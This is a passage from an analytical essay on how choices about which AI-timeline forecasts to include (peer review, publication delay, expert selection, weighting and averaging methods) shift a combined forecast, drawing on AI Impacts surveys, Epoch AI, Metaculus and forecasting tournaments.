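The wait kept a newer forecast from policymakers. Writing in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues called the 2023 survey the most recent large one and gave its date of 2047. Researchers had already answered 2042 more than a year earlier, but nobody outside the project could know that. Their report also cites the 2023 survey by its year of publication, 2025, so a reader could easily mistake its answers for opinions from 2025.

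Let $M(t)$ be the median year that a group of experts would give if someone asked them at time $t$, and let $d$ be the delay before their answers appear. At time $t$, the newest published answer is $M(t-d)$, so the error from the delay is

$$E = M(t-d) - M(t).$$

The published forecast is too late if expected dates are moving earlier ($E$ is positive) and too early if they are moving later.

The AI Impacts surveys include examples of both. The table shows how far off a compiler would have been at the time of each survey with only the previous one available. Portfolio reports the figures for December 2024.

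| Question | Previous survey | New survey | Error from using the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2016: 2061 | 2022: 2060 | 1 year too late |
| HLMI | 2022: 2060 | 2023: 2047 | 13 years too late |
| HLMI | 2023: 2047 | 2024: 2042 | 5 years too late |
| All occupations | 2016: 2136 | 2022: 2164 | 28 years too early |
| All occupations | 2022: 2164 | 2023: 2116 | 48 years too late |
| All occupations | 2023: 2116 | 2024: 2098 | 18 years too late |

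The delay between 2016 and 2022 caused almost no error for HLMI, because opinion hardly moved in those six years. The next gap lasted about 15 months and produced an error of 13 years. The error depends on how fast opinion changes between surveys, which a compiler can't know until the next survey comes out. Some of the movement may be chance variation between samples, particularly for occupations, where 774 people answered in 2023, compared with 1,714 for HLMI.

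Publication delay causes a small error even if nobody learns anything new. Someone who always thinks AI is 23 years away gives a date one year later each year, so the date they gave two years ago is two years earlier than the one they would give now.

Publication delays are a bigger problem for very short forecasts, which can expire before a slow journal publishes them. If Anthropic had sent its March 2025 forecast to a journal that took two years, the paper would have appeared in March 2027, around the end of the period it was meant to predict. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years, and a journal with the same delay couldn't publish that before its deadline. Such a journal can only publish a forecast in time if it looks more than two years ahead, which biases the journal's contents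 towards late dates whichever way opinion is moving.

Delay also affects the evidence that forecasts use. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate they grow by a factor of

$$2^{24/7} \approx 11$$

in two years. A paper that took that long to appear would describe systems able to handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the current ones could.

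### A forecast that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show that compilers cannot correct for delay just by moving old dates earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. A compiler who took the year in the title as his median forecast would therefore have been a year too early on the day of publication.

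At the end of 2025, the forecasts moved later again, and Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By the following spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved his median about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, three months after the group published its new model.

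The group then moved its forecast earlier still. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title gives no probability, and an intelligence explosion isn't the same milestone as an automated coder, so these dates don't form a single series. But they show that the group changed its mind in both directions within about two years. If a paper had used the group's late-2025 views, its dates would have looked too late by the following spring. Dates based on the group's 2024 views would have looked too early at the end of 2025 and roughly current again in November 2026.

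Frequent updates also have a drawback. If a group revises its forecast every quarter, the compiler has to choose which version to include, and can choose a convenient one. A fixed rule, such as using the latest version available on a date chosen in advance, prevents this without requiring journal publication.

### What medicine has measured

In medicine, leaving grey literature out of a review tends to make treatments look more effective. McAuley and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2000) examined 41 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials) that included both published and grey trials. On average, the published trials gave estimates of a treatment's effect that were 15% larger than those from the grey trials. A 2007 review by Hopewell and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined three such studies and put the difference at 9%.

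Both figures compare odds ratios. An odds ratio of 0.80 means that a treatment reduces the odds of a bad outcome by 20%. If a drug's grey trials gave 0.80, its published trials would give about 0.70 with a 15% difference, or about 0.73 with a 9% difference. Leaving out the grey trials would make the drug look better than it is.

These percentages can't be converted into years for AI forecasts. Published and grey trials of a drug usually measure the same effect, so a consistent difference between them suggests that favourable results are more likely to reach a journal. A journal survey and a blog post about AI often differ in milestone, method and date, and any of these could explain a gap between their forecasts.

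The direction of the bias in medicine doesn't carry over to AI forecasts either. Authors and journals find a successful trial more attractive than one that found nothing, but it isn't obvious which AI forecast corresponds to success. An editor might prefer a startling early date or distrust it. The argument that a peer-review rule would shift the collected forecasts toward later dates rests on which sources the rule removes and how long readers must wait for publication, not on the medical evidence.

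Medical reviewers who leave out grey trials usually still have many published ones. In AI forecasting, most of the literature is grey, so excluding it could change the result more than it does in medicine. Medical researchers worked out the effect of excluding grey trials by comparing published and grey results within the same reviews. Someone compiling AI forecasts can similarly calculate the combined forecast with and without the unreviewed entries.

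### Looser rules

Accepting preprints removes most of the delay that journals cause. For the 2023 survey, it would have cut the wait from two years to about ten weeks without changing the forecast date for HLMI. Preprint servers usually keep dated copies of each version, so readers can still check the text. But accepting preprints does little to broaden coverage. It would admit METR's paper but still exclude Metaculus. It would also exclude Cotra's report, Davidson's model and AI 2027 if the compiler used the versions that Sarma and colleagues cite.

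A compiler could also accept reports from institutions, which would admit Davidson's model and the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. The institute collected answers for its 2026 survey from 20 April to 11 May and published the highlights in June. Most of these reports explain their methods, and some organisations, including RAND, have their own review process.

It is hard to decide what counts as an institution. Anthropic is one, and its submission to the US government was a formal document. The news site Cybernews is also an institution, and its survey ran from 1 to 9 October 2026 and reached the press through Playtech within weeks. A compiler who wants to exclude company forecasts would need a separate rule requiring independence. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

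Even that condition can be hard to apply, because financial ties aren't always public. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test for AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. People use results like these to judge how quickly AI is improving, though the test itself is not a forecast.

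Dilmegani's article on AIMultiple uses a third approach, requiring peer review for surveys but not for individuals' statements or forecasting platforms. This has some logic, since reviewers can check a survey's sample, questionnaire and calculations, while a chief executive's remark in an interview has none of these. The rule also keeps Metaculus and the company leaders in the collection.

The drawback is that surveys enter the collection about two years after people answer them, while company leaders' statements can enter the same day. Survey dates also tend to be later than the leaders' dates, so when expected dates are moving earlier, the delay makes researchers and company leaders seem further apart than they are. In early 2026, for example, a chart using the latest published AI Impacts survey would have shown 2047 beside the leaders' current forecasts, although the researchers' most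 recent answer was 2042. The delay would have added five years to the apparent disagreement. Plotting each survey at the date people answered it would at least let readers see that the two groups gave their forecasts at different times.

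## Deciding whose forecasts count

A compiler may accept forecasts only from people who have published AI research, work in a particular field, hold a particular kind of job or have a record of accurate forecasting. Compilers use these rules to find people who know something about when AI will arrive. But the people who qualify may also share an attitude to AI that has little to do with what they know.

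Asking AI researchers is the most common choice, but even that needs a defence. Grace and her colleagues offered one in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), their paper on the 2016 survey. They conceded that political experts had predicted events worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and that AI may seem even harder to predict because it relies on scientific breakthroughs. But they pointed out that long-run progress in areas such as computer hardware and solar energy has been quite steady, and that some trends in AI performance have also been steady enough for researchers to extrapolate. Averaging many people's forecasts also tends to work much better than asking one person at random.

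This defence depends on researchers following the trends. 80,000 Hours points out that someone can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging where the whole field is going.

### Publication record

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2021, and 738 people responded. For the 2023 survey, the researchers added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to more than three times as many people. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

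One paper in the previous year was enough to qualify, so the rule admitted many junior researchers. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years.

A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size, but it leaves room for bias. For every ten years between the average dates given by responders and non-responders, the published date would be 8.5 years away from the average for everyone on the list. The problem may be growing. Portfolio's figures for the December 2024 round imply that the surveyors analysed responses from about 8% of the addresses, compared with 14% on roughly the same basis in 2023.

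The surveyors tried to attract people regardless of their opinions. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. They then looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not.

| Group | Response rate as a share of the overall rate |
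|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% |
| Women | 66% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% |
| People in Asia | 84% |

These differences matter only if the groups forecast different dates, and most don't. The surveyors found that citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts and that most other characteristics had little effect. A compiler who excluded either industry or academia would therefore barely change this survey's date. But few of its industry respondents run AI companies, so the survey is weak evidence about the effect of excluding company leaders.

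Region is the exception. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If people in Asia made up 40% of the invitation list and responded at 84% of the overall rate, they would make up about 34% of respondents. The missing six percentage points, multiplied by 11 years, would make the published date about eight months too late. The effect is small, though the estimate is rough because it treats people who work in Asia and people who studied there as the same group.

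The comparison can't detect a difference in interest between people with similar jobs and backgrounds. To address this, the surveyors note that only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. But 1,113 people, at least 40% of all respondents, chose either that answer or the next one down, "a lot", and they are harder to dismiss as a small minority. Nobody knows what share of the non-responders would have chosen either answer.

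### Did the wider sample cause the 13-year shift?

The combined HLMI forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 as the number of venues rose from two to six. If authors at the four new venues expected HLMI much sooner, adding them could have moved the date without anyone changing their mind.

They would have to be implausibly optimistic to explain the whole shift. Suppose a share $s$ of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and that this group still gave 2060. Treating the combined forecast as a simple average, the other respondents would need an average date of

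$$x = 2060 - \frac{13}{1-s}.$$

If half the respondents came from the original venues, $x$ is 2034, 26 years earlier than the original group's date. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions. A difference small enough to be called "similar" could have moved the combined date by a year or two, but it couldn't explain most of the 13 years.

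Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The surveyors estimated that the median forecast among people asked to name years for fixed probabilities moved about 12 years earlier, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years.

Each survey went to a different year's authors, so some of the change could come from people entering or leaving the field. But turnover would have to be enormous to produce such a large shift in little more than a year, so most of it was probably a real change of opinion, during a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Surveying the same people both times would remove this uncertainty.

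### Field

The choice of field within AI can matter more than the choice of venue. Among the public statements since 2000 that AI Impacts sorted by group, the median forecast from AGI researchers (2033) is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers (2051). In Kruel's interviews, which overlap with those statements, the gap is 31 years. He asked both groups much the same questions, so the gap is hard to explain by differences in what they were discussing.

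AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes such gaps to optimists being more likely to enter AI, especially AGI research. If forecasts depend partly on knowledge and partly on general optimism, experts would then give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they had the same knowledge.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that equally well-informed people would give median years that follow a normal distribution centred on 2060, with a standard deviation of 20 years. Only the half with the earliest dates go into AI, and the half of those with the earliest dates go into AGI. The AGI researchers' average date is then about 2035, and the other AI researchers' is about 2054. This 19-year gap comes entirely from selection, not from any difference in knowledge. Real selection is surely weaker, because people choose careers for many reasons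 besides their views on timing.

The 18-year gap may instead exist because AGI researchers know more about the problem, which AI Impacts accepts is hard to rule out. It also mentions wishful thinking, which could make researchers optimistic after they join a field. Part of the gap may come from the dates of the statements, since AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers made theirs earlier than the others.

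The 2023 survey offers a little evidence against the idea that knowledge leads to earlier dates. Neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on respondents' forecasts for HLMI. But both measure general research experience, and someone who has worked on image recognition for twenty years may know little about AGI. A better test would be to ask students for their forecasts before they choose a specialism. If those who later join AGI projects had already given earlier dates than their peers, that would support selection. If their dates moved earlier only after they joined, knowledge or the influence of colleagues would be a better explanation.

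AI Impacts reasons that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gaps between groups' forecasts. The gap is roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. The second estimate is very weak because it depends on six people outside the field.

Even if selection explained all of the 18-year gap, the AGI researchers' forecasts would be too early by less than 18 years, because the average for the whole field includes them. If they made up 10% of AI researchers, that average would be 1.8 years earlier than the average for the other 90%. Measured against it, the AGI researchers' forecasts would be about 16 years too early and the others' about two years too late.

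Optimists who enter a field bias a collection of forecasts only if they supply more than their share of it. In the public statements, 13 of the 29 forecasts by AI researchers (45%) come from people working on AGI. Weighting the medians of AGI researchers and other AI researchers by their number of forecasts gives an average of 2043. If AGI researchers make up 10% of the field, weighting their median at 10% gives 2049. A compiler who wants to know what AI researchers believe can make this correction without deciding whether the optimists are right.

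### Forecasting record

A compiler who wants accuracy instead might choose people who have been accurate before. Superforecasters qualify by their results in forecasting tournaments, on questions such as whether a country will enter a recession next year. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that they are about 1.5% of a group of volunteers already interested in forecasting, and that tournament questions are much narrower than most real problems. Their skill might therefore not carry over to forecasts about AI.

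The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this on near-term questions. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields made predictions about threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages over four months and had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that helped others become more accurate. They made their last updates on 31 October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

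By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI performance. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions testing the understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

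| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so more on every question. The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same advances in language models helped with all of them. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which makes the experts look about 65 times better. The table is much weaker evidence for the experts than that ratio suggests, because the outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

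Across the subjects with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. For a compiler, pooling many forecasters may therefore matter more than choosing between the two groups.

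The experts' greater optimism sometimes made their forecasts less accurate. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did, as one would expect if optimists are more likely to enter both fields. Their optimism made them more accurate about AI because AI progressed unusually fast.

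The experts' advantage on AI may not be stable either. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. They underestimated progress, and did so again in his contest for 2023. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did, whereas in the institute's tournament experts underestimated it less.

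Requiring a forecasting record also leaves the compiler with a wide range of dates. 80,000 Hours compares the tournament's superforecasters with Samotsvety, another group with an excellent record. The superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. Samotsvety, using the same definition in 2023, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT had come out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely. They were also more likely to have joined because they thought AI was important, so the compiler again has to decide whether interest in AI is a sign of knowledge or of optimism.

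### A self-selected group on 2025 questions

A survey about 2025 made it possible to score some of the people who give very early dates, who are easy to dismiss as enthusiasts. The AI Digest recruited the survey's 421 forecasters mainly through its AI newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, about 12 years earlier than the combined forecast of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

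Epoch AI analysed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which itself forecasts early dates. Five questions were about the best score AI would achieve on a benchmark by the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
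| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The group overestimated progress on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

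The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from afterwards was around 10% too high. These errors partly offset each other when the forecasts were combined.

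These results don't show that the self-selected group was better than the institute's superforecasters. The AI Digest's participants were forecasting about one year ahead and had seen two more years of progress than the tournament's participants, who were forecasting up to three years ahead. A fair comparison would require giving both groups the same questions at the same time.

Among the survey's participants, those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.39$). Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. But even the later group was optimistic by the standards of published researchers. Because 90% of all participants expected HLMI by 2040, we can't tell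 from this result how accurate someone who expected it in 2060 would have been.

### Why correcting for optimism can make a forecast worse

Moving every optimistic group's date later can make a collection less accurate, because an unrepresentative group can still be closer to what happens. Suppose a compiler of the tournament's forecasts had decided in 2022 that experts were too optimistic about their own fields and had replaced their forecasts with the superforecasters'. On the four AI questions, the average probability given to what actually happened would have fallen from 24.6% to 9.7%. The same change would have brought the hydrogen forecast a dollar per kilogram closer to the actual figure. Nobody could have known in 2022 that the change would help in one field and hurt in the other.

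Knowing that a group is too early isn't enough, because the correction also has to be about the right size. If a group's date is $b$ years too early and the compiler adds $c$ years, the new error is $|c-b|$. This is smaller than the original error only if

$$0 < c < 2b.$$

Adding the whole 18-year gap to the AGI researchers' date makes it more accurate only if the date is more than nine years too early. If selection explains a third of the gap and better knowledge explains the rest, their date is six years too early, and adding 18 years makes it 12 years too late.

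Benchmark evidence can't settle how large $b$ is, because two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark progress reveals about progress towards AGI. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy tasks with clear feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so someone could forecast every RE-Bench score correctly and still be badly wrong about when AI will automate research.

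The tournament's results also give little reason to expect that forecasters who are accurate on short-term questions will be accurate on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 answered questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Like forecasts of AGI's arrival, those estimates require judgements about distant events that have never happened.

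More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99% and the experts 91%, a difference too small to show which group had the better view of AGI.

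## How much the inclusion rules move the combined forecast

A compiler can count a survey of 738 researchers as one forecast or as 738. Epoch AI's review of transformative AI forecasts is useful for testing how much such choices matter, because Epoch AI published every forecast it combined, the weights that eight staff members gave them, and its averaging methods. The figures date from around 2022, so they are a poor guide to current opinion, but they can still show how far a compiler's choices move the result.

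Epoch AI averaged explicit models separately from the judgements of people and groups. It used five judgements:

| Forecast | People | Chance of TAI or AGI by 2050 | Weight by headcount | Epoch AI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 738 | 40% | 69.5% | 8% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 314 | 63% | 29.6% | 23% |
| Samotsvety | 8 | 60% | 0.8% | 40% |
| Cotra | 1 | 60% | 0.1% | 17% |
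| Karnofsky | 1 | 44% | 0.1% | 12% |

The average chance by 2050 is 47% when weighted by headcount, 53% with equal weights, and 57% with Epoch AI's weights. Headcount weighting gives the last three entries about 1% of the total weight, so the result is essentially the survey's, with some adjustment from Metaculus. Epoch AI's staff based their weights on how likely they thought each source was to be well calibrated on this question, and gave Samotsvety's eight members five times the weight of the 738 researchers.

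Dilmegani's article on AIMultiple weights surveys by their number of respondents. If its 10,000 predictions formed a single pool, the 18 individuals would have 0.2% of the weight and hardly affect the average. Dilmegani's separate averages for each category and year avoid this, but a large survey can still far outweigh a small one from the same year. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, which gives it about 28 times the weight of a survey of 100 people. That count is too high for weighting HLMI forecasts, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports only 1,714 answers about HLMI.

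Headcount would be the right weight if surveys went wrong only by asking too few people. They also go wrong through their wording and their choice of respondents, and a larger sample doesn't reduce those errors. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of individual answers, $n$ the number of respondents and $\tau$ the typical error from wording and selection. If surveys make these errors independently, the best weight for each is proportional to

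$$\frac{1}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 40 years and $\tau$ is 10. The survey of 2,778 people should then get about 1.15 times the weight of the survey of 100. These values are invented, but 10 years is not an unreasonably large guess for $\tau$, because the form of the question alone moved the 2023 survey's date for HLMI by 17 years.

### Forecasts that draw on each other

Epoch AI's full list has ten forecasts, five from models and five from judgements, but fewer than ten independent opinions. Cotra appears both as the author of the biological anchors model and as a forecaster, and Epoch AI notes that she derived her later personal forecast from the same model after revising some of its inputs. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the list. Epoch AI also says that Samotsvety's members were selected partly for their results on Metaculus, so some of the same people may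 have contributed to both the Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasts.

Statisticians measure this kind of overlap by the correlation between forecasters' errors. If $n$ forecasts are equally reliable and every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is $1 + (n-1)r$ times what it would be for independent forecasts. The average is therefore only as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

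independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with $r = 0.5$ count as about 1.8, and a hundred count as 1.98. However many more the compiler adds, the total never exceeds $1/r$, which here is two.

Choosing $r$ is difficult because nobody can observe the errors until the milestone arrives. A compiler has to guess it from which forecasters read each other's work and which used the same data. Similar predicted dates aren't enough to show dependence, because independent forecasters who are all roughly right will also agree.

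Correlation between forecasts makes their average less reliable. Correcting for it leaves the average unchanged if all the forecasts are equally correlated, but moves it if only some of them depend on each other. Suppose a model gives 2040, its author gives 2040 as a personal view, and an unrelated forecaster gives 2060. Counting all three equally gives an average of about 2047. If the model and its author always make the same error, they should count as one forecast, and the average becomes 2050. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.33 forecasts, and the average is about 2049.

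Epoch AI averaged models and judgements separately, so Cotra's model and her personal forecast are never in the same average. The overlap between them still affected the weights. Epoch AI observes that staff who trusted her model tended to trust her personal forecast too, and the weights on the two have a correlation of about 0.6 across the eight published sets. Someone who treats the two combined forecasts as separate evidence therefore counts her model twice.

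Language models are an extreme example, though here the forecast is the probability of a catastrophe rather than a date. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers to the same question ran from 0% to 70%.

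Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts, so their narrower range is not necessarily a sign of precision. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If the errors in the 241 answers had a correlation of 0.9, the answers would carry only as much information as about 1.1 independent ones. Newer models also agreed more closely than older ones, possibly just because they share more training data. Adding the models' answers to a collection that includes the surveys they echo would count those surveys twice.

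### Removing one of Epoch AI's models

The explicit models disagreed far more than the judgements did, so excluding one model can change the combined forecast much more than excluding one judgement. Besides Cotra's model, Epoch AI's list includes "semi-informative priors", which treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next will succeed. An insights-based model estimates how many of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made. The other two are the models of brain simulation (whole brain emulation) and of jumps in economic growth (phase transitions).

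| Model | Chance by 2050 | Weight | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 11% |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | 36% |
| Insights-based model | 8% | 0.03 | 29% |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 | 29% |
| Phase transitions | 8% | 0.16 | 33% |

Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives

$$0.50(47) + 0.28(11) + 0.03(8) + 0.03(25) + 0.16(8) \approx 29\%.$$

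Leaving out Cotra's model and rescaling the other weights so that they add up to one gives 11%. Any inclusion rule that excludes her report therefore cuts the combined chance by nearly two thirds, whatever the rule's purpose. Excluding the insights-based model changes almost nothing. In general, if $P$ is the original average, removing an entry with weight $w$ and probability $p$ changes it by

$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,(P-p).$$

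Excluding an entry changes the combined forecast substantially only when the entry has a lot of weight and lies far from the average. A compiler can use this to identify which exclusions need a careful defence.

Epoch AI reports 27% for 2050 instead of 29%, probably because it fitted gamma curves before averaging, and these usually can't pass exactly through three known points. Its published averages also differ from the sums of the table values by about two percentage points for 2030 and three for 2100.

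Weighting the five models equally gives 20%, nine points lower than Epoch AI's weights give. The eight staff members who weighted the models also disagreed with each other, with one giving Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 and another giving it 0.14. Applying each person's weights separately produces averages from 16% to 41%, a range that publishing only the combined figure would have hidden.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

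Epoch AI used a linear average for the models because it treated each one as a possible description of the world. The combined probability is then a sum over the models, where each term is the chance that the model's assumptions are correct times the chance of TAI if they are. This works well if exactly one model can be right. But the assumptions behind biological anchors and whole brain emulation could both be true, or all five models could be wrong, so the weights only roughly approximate the chance that each model's assumptions are correct.

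For judgements, Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 60% means odds of 1.5. The combined probability $P$ satisfies

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

Epoch AI chose the geometric mean because each forecaster had already considered many kinds of evidence, and it considered this method good practice for combining such views. Applying both methods to the same entries separates the effect of the method from that of the selection.

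| Entries and weights | Linear average, 2050 | Geometric mean of odds, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, Epoch AI's weights | 29% | 24% |
| Five models, equal weights | 20% | 16% |
| Models without biological anchors | 11% | 10% |
| Five judgements, Epoch AI's weights | 57% | 57% |
| Five judgements, equal weights | 53% | 53% |
| Judgements without Cotra | 57% | 57% |

The averaging methods agree for the judgement-based forecasts, which range from 40% to 63%. They differ by five percentage points for the full set of models, much less than the effect of removing Cotra's model. The rounded figures for 2050 are more sensitive to the weights than to the averaging method, although Epoch AI warns that its combined dates are even more sensitive to the method than to the weights.

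The averaging method matters more when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. In an example from AI Impacts, two forecasters say 1% and 10%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the linear average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adding one sceptic who gave 0.1% by 2050 to Epoch AI's five judgements, with a tenth of the total weight, would lower the linear average from 57% to 51% and the geometric mean to 39%.

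Whether that is desirable depends on whether the sceptic has good grounds for saying 0.1% rather than 2%. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, regardless of the other forecasts. AI Impacts couldn't use the method on its 2023 survey because, in almost any year, many respondents' fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%. Capping the extreme answers avoids the problem, but then the cap largely determines the result. AI Impacts found that the survey's linear average was roughly equivalent to a geometric mean with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%.

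### Applying the rules to current forecasts

A similar test on newer forecasts has to use median years, because few of the sources publish a full set of probabilities. The Metaculus dates below come from the site's list of AGI questions in July 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the December 2024 survey, and Portfolio reports the survey's forecast dates.

| Forecast | Milestone | When asked | Median year |
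|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | July 2026 | 2028 |
| Cybernews survey | AGI | October 2026 | About 2029 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | July 2026 | 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
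| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |

The Cybernews date is an estimate. Playtech reports that 22.3% of respondents said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The first two groups total 46.6%, so the median respondent is near the start of the third. Assuming that the third group's answers are spread evenly over the period, the median falls in 2029. Respondents chose when they thought AGI would arrive, which may differ from the year by which they would give it a 50% chance of arriving.

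The next table applies each rule to the original seven entries, weighted equally. For the review rule, the December 2024 survey counts as unreviewed because AI Impacts' announcement names no journal.

| Rule | Entries left | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2042 |
| Peer-reviewed only | 1 | 2047 |
| Asked in the twelve months to October 2026 | 5 | 2032 |
| HLMI only | 2 | 2044–45 |
| The institute's AGI definition only | 2 | 2048–49 |
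| No crowd platforms | 5 | 2047 |
| One entry per organisation | 4 | 2037 |
| Last twelve months and no crowd platforms | 3 | 2047 |
| Last twelve months and peer-reviewed | 0 | None |

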